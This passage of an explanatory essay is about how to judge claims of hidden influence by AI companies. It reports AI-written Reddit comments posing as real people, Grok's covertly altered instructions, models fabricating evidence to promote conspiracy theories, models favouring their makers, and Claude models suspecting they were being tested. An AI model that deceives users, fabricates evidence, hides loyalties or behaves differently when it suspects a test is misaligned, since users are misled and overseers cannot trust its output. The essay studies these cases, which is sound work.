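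So the strongest conclusion is about Build American AI, which paid people to present a political message as their own opinion. The payments are little evidence for or against the message itself. The following month, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had covertly tried to influence American debates about AI. OpenAI has an interest in publicising foreign meddling in debates about its industry, and outsiders can't inspect the banned accounts. But if the finding is right, the influencers were telling their followers about a real problem while hiding that they were paid to do so.

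Groups that warn about AI also recruit influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes content creators gathering in Berkeley to learn how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. The organisers did this openly, which is better than what Build American AI did, but creators still need to tell followers who see only the finished video about any money or training behind it.

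### AI comments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025, its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for about four months. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive AI is.

The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments from accounts that posed as ordinary people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, they used a second AI model to guess a user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. They also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

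The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and then told the forum. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it, and that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's old discussions, without deceiving anyone there. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to block publication. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

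The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments usually did. This figure calls for caution because it compares comments the researchers carefully produced for the purpose with whatever people happened to write, including careless one-line replies, and because no journal reviewed the draft.

According to the draft, no user publicly suspected during those four months that the accounts belonged to an AI. This finding matters more for judging claims about hidden influence. A handful of academics ran the accounts with models that anyone could use, so the fact that nobody has noticed bots on a forum is poor evidence that it has none. But this applies to every forum and every suspected culprit, so it doesn't make any particular accusation more likely to be true.

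### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X, so a few words added to its standing instructions can change what millions of people read.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to display its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real and blamed an employee who, he said, had added it without approval and hadn't yet absorbed the company's culture. xAI removed the instruction.

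In May 2025, Grok began replying to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had often promoted. Within about a day, xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at around 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't publicly name the person responsible.

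Many people assumed that Musk had ordered the change, and he had the motive and authority to do so. But an employee who shared his views, wanted to please him, or wanted to embarrass him could also have made it. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that somebody inside the company secretly changed what a widely used chatbot told the public about politics, and that the company's own checks didn't stop it.

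Some of the July changes to Grok were public. Musk had complained that Grok was too left-wing and announced an improved version. Its published instructions now included not shying away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a separate update, which was live for 16 hours and included an instruction not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Outsiders therefore may not see everything that affects a chatbot's answers, even when a company publishes some of its instructions.

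The New York Times later put dozens of political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, although about a third had moved to the left. In one unusually clear case, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called this answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates.

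This is good evidence for Davidson's claim that Musk was having Grok's instructions altered to promote his political views. But in July Musk did much of this publicly. An owner who announces that he is changing his chatbot's politics may be misusing his power, but he isn't conspiring. "Conspiracy" better describes the changes in February and May, but only if more than one person was involved, which xAI denied in February and left unclear in May.

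### How "gaming out" became "plot"

Details shifted as the stories about the coalition and the influencer campaign spread. A report from October 2026 shows this more clearly, because the original is easy to compare with many of the retellings.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were "privately gaming out" how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI disaster. They expected a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and expected Democrats in Congress to respond by trying to shut AI down. Curi wrote that the planning consisted mainly of "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would seek after a disaster.

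Curi also included facts that make the exercises look ordinary, noting that many companies plan for emergencies and that the Pentagon has run war games for decades. She found it unusual that many top AI researchers and executives considered a major incident inevitable. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company's exercises covered a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. The first published version already included OpenAI's statement, and Axios made only small edits later that morning, such as changing the label on one paragraph from "The risk" to "Threat level".

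The most suggestive word, "plot", came from Axios's own headline. It can mean to map something out, but applied to powerful people it usually means to conspire. The article itself uses "gaming out", which describes what people do in an exercise. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) repeated the headline about five hours later and quoted only two sentences. It left out OpenAI's statement and the fact that such planning is common, and added a prediction that no amount of preparation would save the companies from a break-up. Someone who read only this version would have had no reason to take "plot" in its innocent sense.

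The event described as "inevitable" also changed. Curi reported that many insiders thought "a major incident" was inevitable. The headline of Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) applies the word to a "catastrophic" event. The article itself is more careful, mentioning that plenty of companies run disaster drills and including OpenAI's denial, although it also describes the executives as "quietly rehearsing". Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) kept OpenAI's denial and the half of Curi's sentence about a major incident being inevitable, but dropped the half about scenario planning being common.

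Curi had also written that many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) attributed this expectation to the companies, though one of them had just told Curi that it treated no scenario as inevitable. Here too the article corrects the headline, explaining that preparing for a crisis doesn't mean executives think it is bound to happen. But it understates Curi's sourcing by attributing her story to "an unnamed insider", when she had cited many.

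Other retellings changed what the executives were preparing for. Curi described them preparing for the political reaction to a disaster. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes the labs running scenarios of "a runaway AI wreaking havoc", which makes the disaster itself the subject of the exercise. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Giants Prepare for a “Catastrophic AI Event” and the Revolt That Could Follow*, wrote in the summary line that the companies were "quietly preparing for a catastrophe".

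None of these versions accuses the companies of planning to cause a disaster, and most of the individual changes are defensible. Together, though, the changes produce a story in which companies plot in secret, know that a catastrophe is coming within a year, and have already decided what happens next. This makes the companies sound responsible for the catastrophe. A post claiming that "AI bosses are plotting a catastrophe so that they can write the laws afterwards" would need to add only the intention to cause it, which nothing in Curi's reporting supports.

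People have made this mistake before. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, an exercise in managing an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. When a real one began a few months later, many people took the exercise as proof that the organisers had planned the pandemic. But public health experts had been expecting a pandemic for years, which is why they run such exercises.

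An AI company that meant to cause a disaster would probably plan for the aftermath, but so would an honest company that feared one. If 95% of guilty companies and 90% of innocent ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the planning is almost useless as evidence of intent. Such fears were already public. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event Where Their Tech Causes a Horrific Catastrophe*, had relayed a report in The Economist that heads of AI companies worried about a disaster that would turn the public against their technology.

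Curi's article supports a more modest criticism. After a disaster, frightened politicians may pass whatever draft is ready, and AI companies want to have influenced that draft. Even if no company wants a disaster, this is a good reason for Congress to get advice from people outside those companies before one happens.

### What the cases do to larger claims

These cases show that some people in and around the AI industry will hide funding or influence. They are much weaker evidence that anyone plans to seize power, because people hide funding for many smaller reasons.

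Suppose it had been Northlake that secretly funded a children's coalition. The discovery would affect three claims about the company very differently. The numbers are again invented:

| Claim about Northlake | Before the discovery | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hiding its role in another campaign | 20% | 5 | 56% |
| Its chatbot has a secret loyalty | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Its leaders plan to seize control of the country | 0.05% | 1.2 | 0.06% |

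The first ratio is high because a company that hides its role once has probably learned how, and may have staff who see nothing wrong with it. The last is close to 1 because nearly every company that would hide its funding just wants a favourable law. It could be below 1, since people planning a coup might avoid small scandals that draw attention to them.

The Grok cases matter more for the claim about the chatbot. The starting figure of 1 in 200 for Northlake assumed only a one in four chance that somebody at xAI had deliberately made Grok 4 consult Musk's opinions. The instruction from February 2025 removes much of that doubt, because xAI admitted that an employee had added it on purpose, and it protected two particular people. A reader who counts it as a secret loyalty would start four times higher, at 1 in 50. The evidence that raised 1 in 200 to 40%, including the internal document,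 would then raise 1 in 50 to 73%. But Grok's instruction was crude and users could find it by asking, while the columnist alleges something much better hidden. Readers who find that difference important have reason to stay closer to 1 in 200.

The cases also shouldn't be combined as evidence against one company. OpenAI didn't post the comments on Reddit, the Zurich researchers didn't pay any influencers, and neither had anything to do with Grok. Giving each of the four cases a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplying them yields about 5, but that counts a Swiss university's conduct as evidence against OpenAI. Together, the cases are evidence only of how common hidden influence is, and so of how likely the next accusation is to be true before its own evidence is considered. Even that estimate requires some idea of how many campaigns, experiments and chatbots involved no hidden influence.

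The cases also differ in how many people had to know. Both the coalition and SM4 were likely to be exposed, because the coalition had to email strangers for support and SM4 had to offer money to influencers who could show the offer to a reporter. The Zurich experiment on Reddit needed only a small team, and xAI described the February change to Grok as the work of one employee. This fits the warning from Davidson and his colleagues that AI can reduce the number of accomplices needed. The Zurich experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it, and the May change to Grok because it was so clumsy that the chatbot brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. A subtler change that nobody disclosed might have gone unnoticed.

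The speed with which these secrets came out is therefore no reason for comfort. Any hidden influence that began in 2025 or later and is already public must have come out within two years. If a deception as durable as the one in Guatemala began in the same period, it wouldn't be on the list yet.

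## How well people tell real conspiracies from false ones

A person with good judgment would believe the true claim that the FBI sent letters to break up activists' marriages and reject the false claim that the organisers of Event 201 planned a pandemic. Psychologists have only recently begun to test how well people can tell such claims apart. They used to ask mostly about unfounded theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landings, and counted each rejection as a sign of good thinking. Someone who rejects every claim about a plot, including true ones such as Watergate, would get a perfect score on such a test.

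### Hits, misses and false alarms

The newer tests use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. A radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or just noise, and can be right or wrong in two ways. So can someone who hears about a plot:

| | The conspiracy is real | The theory is unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| **The person believes it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The person doesn't believe it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

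Suppose three people each judge 16 real conspiracies and 16 unfounded theories:

| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Sceptic | 3 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Careful reader | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The believer and the sceptic differ mainly in response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject conspiracy claims. The careful reader is better at discrimination, which means believing real conspiracies more than unfounded ones. If a psychologist had asked only about the unfounded theories, the sceptic would have looked like the best thinker of the three.

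People usually rate claims on a scale instead of answering yes or no, so researchers treat each point on the scale as a possible cut-off for belief. At each cut-off, they work out the share of real conspiracies believed (hits) and the share of unfounded ones believed (false alarms), then plot one against the other. The area under this curve measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen real conspiracy higher than a randomly chosen unfounded one, with ties counting as half.

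For example, suppose someone rates two real conspiracies 8 and 4, and two unfounded theories 5 and 1. The real conspiracy gets the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the area is 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1. Someone who gives everything the same rating, whether 0 or 9, scores 0.5, which is also what flipping a coin scores on average.

### Believers, sceptics and good discriminators

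*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 247, 663 and 343 people. In the first two, participants rated 32 conspiracy claims from 0 (completely false) to 9 (completely true). Half of the claims were verified, meaning that documents support them and they are now part of the official record. The other half lacked compelling evidence.

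The average areas were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63. So a typical participant, given one verified and one unverified claim, would have rated the verified one higher only about six times in ten. The public probably does somewhat better, because Robson and colleagues deliberately recruited many people who believed fringe claims, such as that global warming is a hoax. In the second study, people who strongly believed at least one of four such claims averaged 0.54, compared with 0.70 for those who rejected all four.

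The believers in fringe claims also rated verified conspiracies higher than others did, with an average of 5.4 against 4.2. But the gap was wider for unverified claims, which they rated 4.9 against 2.2. They recognized more of the real conspiracies mainly because they were more inclined to suspect conspiracies in general.

Robson and colleagues then divided participants into three groups. Good discriminators had an area of at least 0.7. Everyone else was an indiscriminate believer or an indiscriminate sceptic, depending on whether they leaned towards belief or doubt. The researchers compared the groups on general knowledge, scientific reasoning and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

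| Group | People | Average area | General knowledge (of 100) | Puzzles (of 7) | Scientific reasoning (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: believers | 258 | 0.51 | 71 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Study 2: sceptics | 205 | 0.56 | 71 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Study 2: good discriminators | 200 | 0.80 | 78 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Study 3: believers | 129 | 0.50 | 71 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Study 3: sceptics | 98 | 0.57 | 72 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
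| Study 3: good discriminators | 116 | 0.83 | 80 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

Good discriminators did best on every measure in both studies. In the second study, sceptics and believers did not differ significantly on any measure. In the third, sceptics did better than believers on the puzzles and on scientific reasoning, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the sceptics' slightly better discrimination.

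So rejecting all conspiracy theories is not a sign of clear thinking, although people who tended to reject them scored slightly better on some of the tests. The groups are also imprecise, because with only 16 claims of each kind, luck can easily shift one person's area by 0.1, enough to move many people across the 0.7 cutoff.

In the third study, general knowledge, scientific reasoning, trust in experts and a less suspicious outlook each predicted greater skill at telling real conspiracies from false ones, even after the researchers accounted for the others. Formal education did not predict this skill. Conservatives did somewhat worse in the second study, but politics made no clear difference of its own in the third.

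### Suspicious people and trusting people

Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to suspect that secret plots lie behind events. In *To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?*, Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied people low and high in it, with 331 French speakers from France, Switzerland and Belgium and 576 English speakers from the United States and Britain. People low in conspiracy mentality told warranted claims from unwarranted ones better than people high in it, but they also underestimated how common conspiracies are. This presumably means they underestimated how many of the claims in the test were warranted, since nobody knows how common conspiracies are in the world.

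These results fit those of Robson and colleagues, who found that conspiracy mentality was more closely linked to a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories (response bias) than to difficulty telling them apart. *Blinded by the Lies or Lifting the Blinds?* reports a similar pattern from large surveys in Germany and Britain. Conspiracy mentality was associated with response bias, while knowledge of the news media and open-minded thinking were associated with the ability to tell plausible theories from implausible ones.

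*When Belief in Warranted Conspiracy Theories is Warranted* reports that, in two American samples, conspiracy mentality was associated with belief in warranted conspiracies, and suggests that a suspicious outlook may therefore have some value. However, conspiracy mentality was even more strongly associated with belief in unwarranted ones, so suspicious people may recognize real conspiracies simply because they are inclined to believe in conspiracies generally.

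Which error is more common depends on how many of the theories in circulation are true. Suppose there are 1,000 theories and 40 of them are true. Someone who rejects them all is right 960 times. The careful reader from the earlier example, who believes 75% of real conspiracies and 25% of unfounded theories, is right only 750 times, because they believe 240 false theories and reject 10 true ones. This supports Harris's advice to start with a low probability. But the person who rejects everything finds none of the 40 real plots, while the careful reader narrows 1,000 theories down to 270 that include 30 of the real ones. That shorter list would greatly help an investigator, as long as nobody treats the 270 as proven.

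### Judging plots that aren't in the history books

The main weakness of these tests is that every verified conspiracy in them is already on the public record. Anyone who has read about Tuskegee or COINTELPRO will recognise them, which may partly explain why general knowledge predicted discrimination so well. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects beliefs formed over a lifetime. So someone with a high score may know a lot of history but be no better than others at judging whether Northlake tampered with its chatbot.

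One way around this is to invent the theories. Dolan (2024), in *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories*, describes how Marius Frenken and his colleagues had 122 German students rate 11 fictitious theories, then picked three that seemed plausible and three that didn't. One of the plausible theories, quoted in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, was that a shadowy organisation uses advanced AI to spread propaganda and sway elections. One of the implausible ones was that a government stages a terrorist attack on a train station to stay in power.

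A new group of 271 people then rated the six theories. People with weaker reasoning skills found the implausible theories more believable than others did, but reasoning skills made no clear difference to ratings of the plausible ones. More suspicious people rated both kinds as more likely, especially the implausible ones.

This result should be read with caution because the students judged how plausible the theories sounded, and none of the theories was true. Governments have also staged attacks, as Nazi Germany did at one of its own radio stations in 1939. Believing the story about AI and elections without evidence would not show good judgment, even though the students found it plausible.

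Frenken's second study, with 292 people, is more relevant to unresolved claims about AI. Participants read about an invented event and several possible explanations for it, one of them a conspiracy. They then received more information in stages and rated the explanations again at each stage. Even after the new information had undermined the conspiracy explanation, highly suspicious people still found it more plausible than other participants did. Nobody could rely on knowledge of history, and everyone saw the same evidence. But the researchers wrote the clues to point to one answer, whereas the evidence about a real AI company is usually incomplete, and the company often holds the rest.

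A better test would use real cases with the names removed and include only the evidence available before the answer came out. Participants might read what cryptographers knew in 2007 about Dual EC and about the unexplained curve seeds, then estimate the probability of sabotage in each case. Researchers could score these estimates because the suspicion about Dual EC was almost certainly right and the one about the seeds was almost certainly wrong. They would need many such pairs to learn much about any one person.

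Such a test should also check whether people apply the same standard to claims that suit their views and claims that don't. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish a general tendency to believe claims from a tendency to believe those that fit one's existing views. Someone who dislikes OpenAI may need strong evidence to believe most conspiracy claims but little evidence to believe one about Sam Altman. To detect this, researchers could give half the participants a claim about OpenAI and the other half the same claim about a company they like.

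### Knowing which of your beliefs are guesses

Few outsiders know much about how companies train their models, so it helps if they recognise the limits of their knowledge. In *Knowing what I don't know*, Pummerer, Winter and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in 541 people in Germany and 690 in the United States. Participants judged 30 statements about subjects such as geography and art, and said how sure they were of each answer.

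The researchers wanted to know whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Suppose two people each get 20 of the 30 answers right and are 80% confident on average. The first is 90% sure of her right answers and 60% sure of her wrong ones, while the second is 80% sure of every answer. They are equally accurate and equally overconfident overall, but only the first has a good idea of which answers to double-check.

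People who believed popular conspiracy theories were a little worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge, even when they knew as much as other people. The link was weak, and in the American study it disappeared once the researchers accounted for open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Most of the theories they asked about were implausible, so the results don't show whether people who know their limits are better at recognising real plots.

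### What conversations with AI change

Many psychologists used to think that facts alone could hardly shift belief in a conspiracy theory. Experiments with chatbots have weakened that view. In the latest, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model and rated it again. In the first of two studies, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see what made it work:

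| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with facts | 10.9 points |
| The AI tries to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade people without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

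Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. The other differences are too small to interpret, because the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least about six or seven points.

The second study used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a group who chatted with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points among those who didn't. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8 points. Of the people who had leaned toward belief before discussing their theory, 23% leaned toward disbelief afterwards. So evidence could sway these believers, although most still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

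The study doesn't show whether people got better at telling real conspiracies from false ones. Each participant rated only one theory, which they already believed, and the AI argued against it. The conversation made the person more accurate if the theory was false, but a persuasive AI would have made them less accurate if it was true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. When told to use only accurate information, the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against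 the theory it was supposed to promote. Even then, it could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points. The companies have since replaced these models, but the experiment shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions, and that three of the four had not done so.

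People therefore tend to move toward whatever the AI argues, at least when it offers something that looks like evidence. A conversation can make them better at telling real conspiracies from false ones only if the AI is good at it. GPT-5.2's resistance helped in this experiment, because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories across the four studies as false and only 2% as true. But with so few true theories, the experiment can't rule out that GPT-5.2 was an indiscriminate sceptic that would argue against any alleged plot.

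Trying to lower belief in a conspiracy theory is riskier while events are still unfolding, because investigators may not yet know which theories are true. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories of this kind in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

### More disbelief or better judgment

Other methods of changing belief have the same problem. According to *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, about half of the methods researchers had tested relied on priming, such as getting people into an analytical frame of mind beforehand. When priming worked, most of its effects were small or very small. *Fighting fire with fire* also describes the overall evidence on interventions as modest and mixed. Even a large effect would be hard to interpret if researchers measured only belief in unfounded theories.

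Suppose a student believes 10 of 16 real conspiracies and 8 of 16 unfounded ones before a lesson, and 5 of the real ones and 3 of the unfounded ones afterwards. The lesson mostly made her more sceptical of everything. A test with only unfounded theories would make the lesson look like a great success, because it would not show that the number of real conspiracies she believes also fell by half.

*True discernment or blind scepticism?* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) examined how well people tell real conspiracies from false ones. Its two studies, with 1,766 people, compared priming, two kinds of inoculation and a new method called Discernment. Inoculation warns people about misleading arguments before they meet them. The Discernment message discouraged blind scepticism and reminded people not to reject an idea just because someone had labelled it a conspiracy, according to University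 College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*.

Inoculation made people less likely to fall for new implausible theories but did not help them judge plausible ones. Only the Discernment message improved their judgment of both. The theories were new to the participants, so they couldn't recall the answers. Plausible theories aren't necessarily true, though, and the effects across all the methods ranged from small to moderate. The result is still a good reason to include plausible theories in every such test. Without them, a course that taught people to spot the CONSPIR traits might seem to work even if it also made them dismiss engineers with real evidence.

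### Asking a chatbot about its maker

A chatbot has a conflict of interest when asked about an accusation against the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether this affects its answers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether an article was correct or what it showed about the company's chief executive. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

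The researchers had to allow for the possibility that some companies have milder scandals and some models are more lenient toward every company. In an invented example, on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok scores 0.60 on stories about its maker, xAI, and 0.45 on stories about other companies, while the other models score 0.50 on both. Grok's partiality is then 0.15. A partiality of 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company completely and always condemned the others.

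By this measure, xAI's models had a partiality of 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of partiality in the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The differences are too small for a user to notice in one conversation, but they could add up over millions.

One story was about Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views before answering. The starting probability for Northlake came from the same episode. When asked how readers should change their dealings with xAI, Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and called the habit "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical of Grok's answers.

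They offer three possible explanations for the partiality. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the partiality by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. Or a model may have developed the tendency without anyone aiming for it. Only the first could involve a secret loyalty. The results can't show which explanation is right, so they don't prove that xAI intentionally made Grok partial.

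The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. That may be real progress, but the models may also have recognised the test. In at least 23 answers, Claude models expressed suspicion about stories too recent for their training data. One answer suggested that the user might be testing whether Claude would believe "fabricated documents that cast Anthropic negatively". A model may therefore treat genuine news as a forgery, which could be a serious problem for anyone asking about a new scandal.

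Partiality also doesn't appear in every task. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the chance that language models would lead to AGI, with the question naming different companies. GPT-5.5's estimate didn't change when the question named OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 4% lower when it named Google.

Suppose a reader pastes the columnist's article into Northlake's chatbot, which replies that the accusation is baseless. A chatbot with a secret loyalty would probably say this, but so might an honest one that had never seen the company's records. The reply is therefore weak evidence either way. Any facts it cites may still be useful if the reader can check them elsewhere.

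Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. A second model helps less if it was trained on the same news reports, and a rival's model may have a bias of its own. The reader could also replace Northlake's name with an invented one and ask again several times. If the chatbot regularly recommends an outside audit for the invented company but not for Northlake, the reader has found a bias worth reporting, though any of the three explanations could account for the difference.
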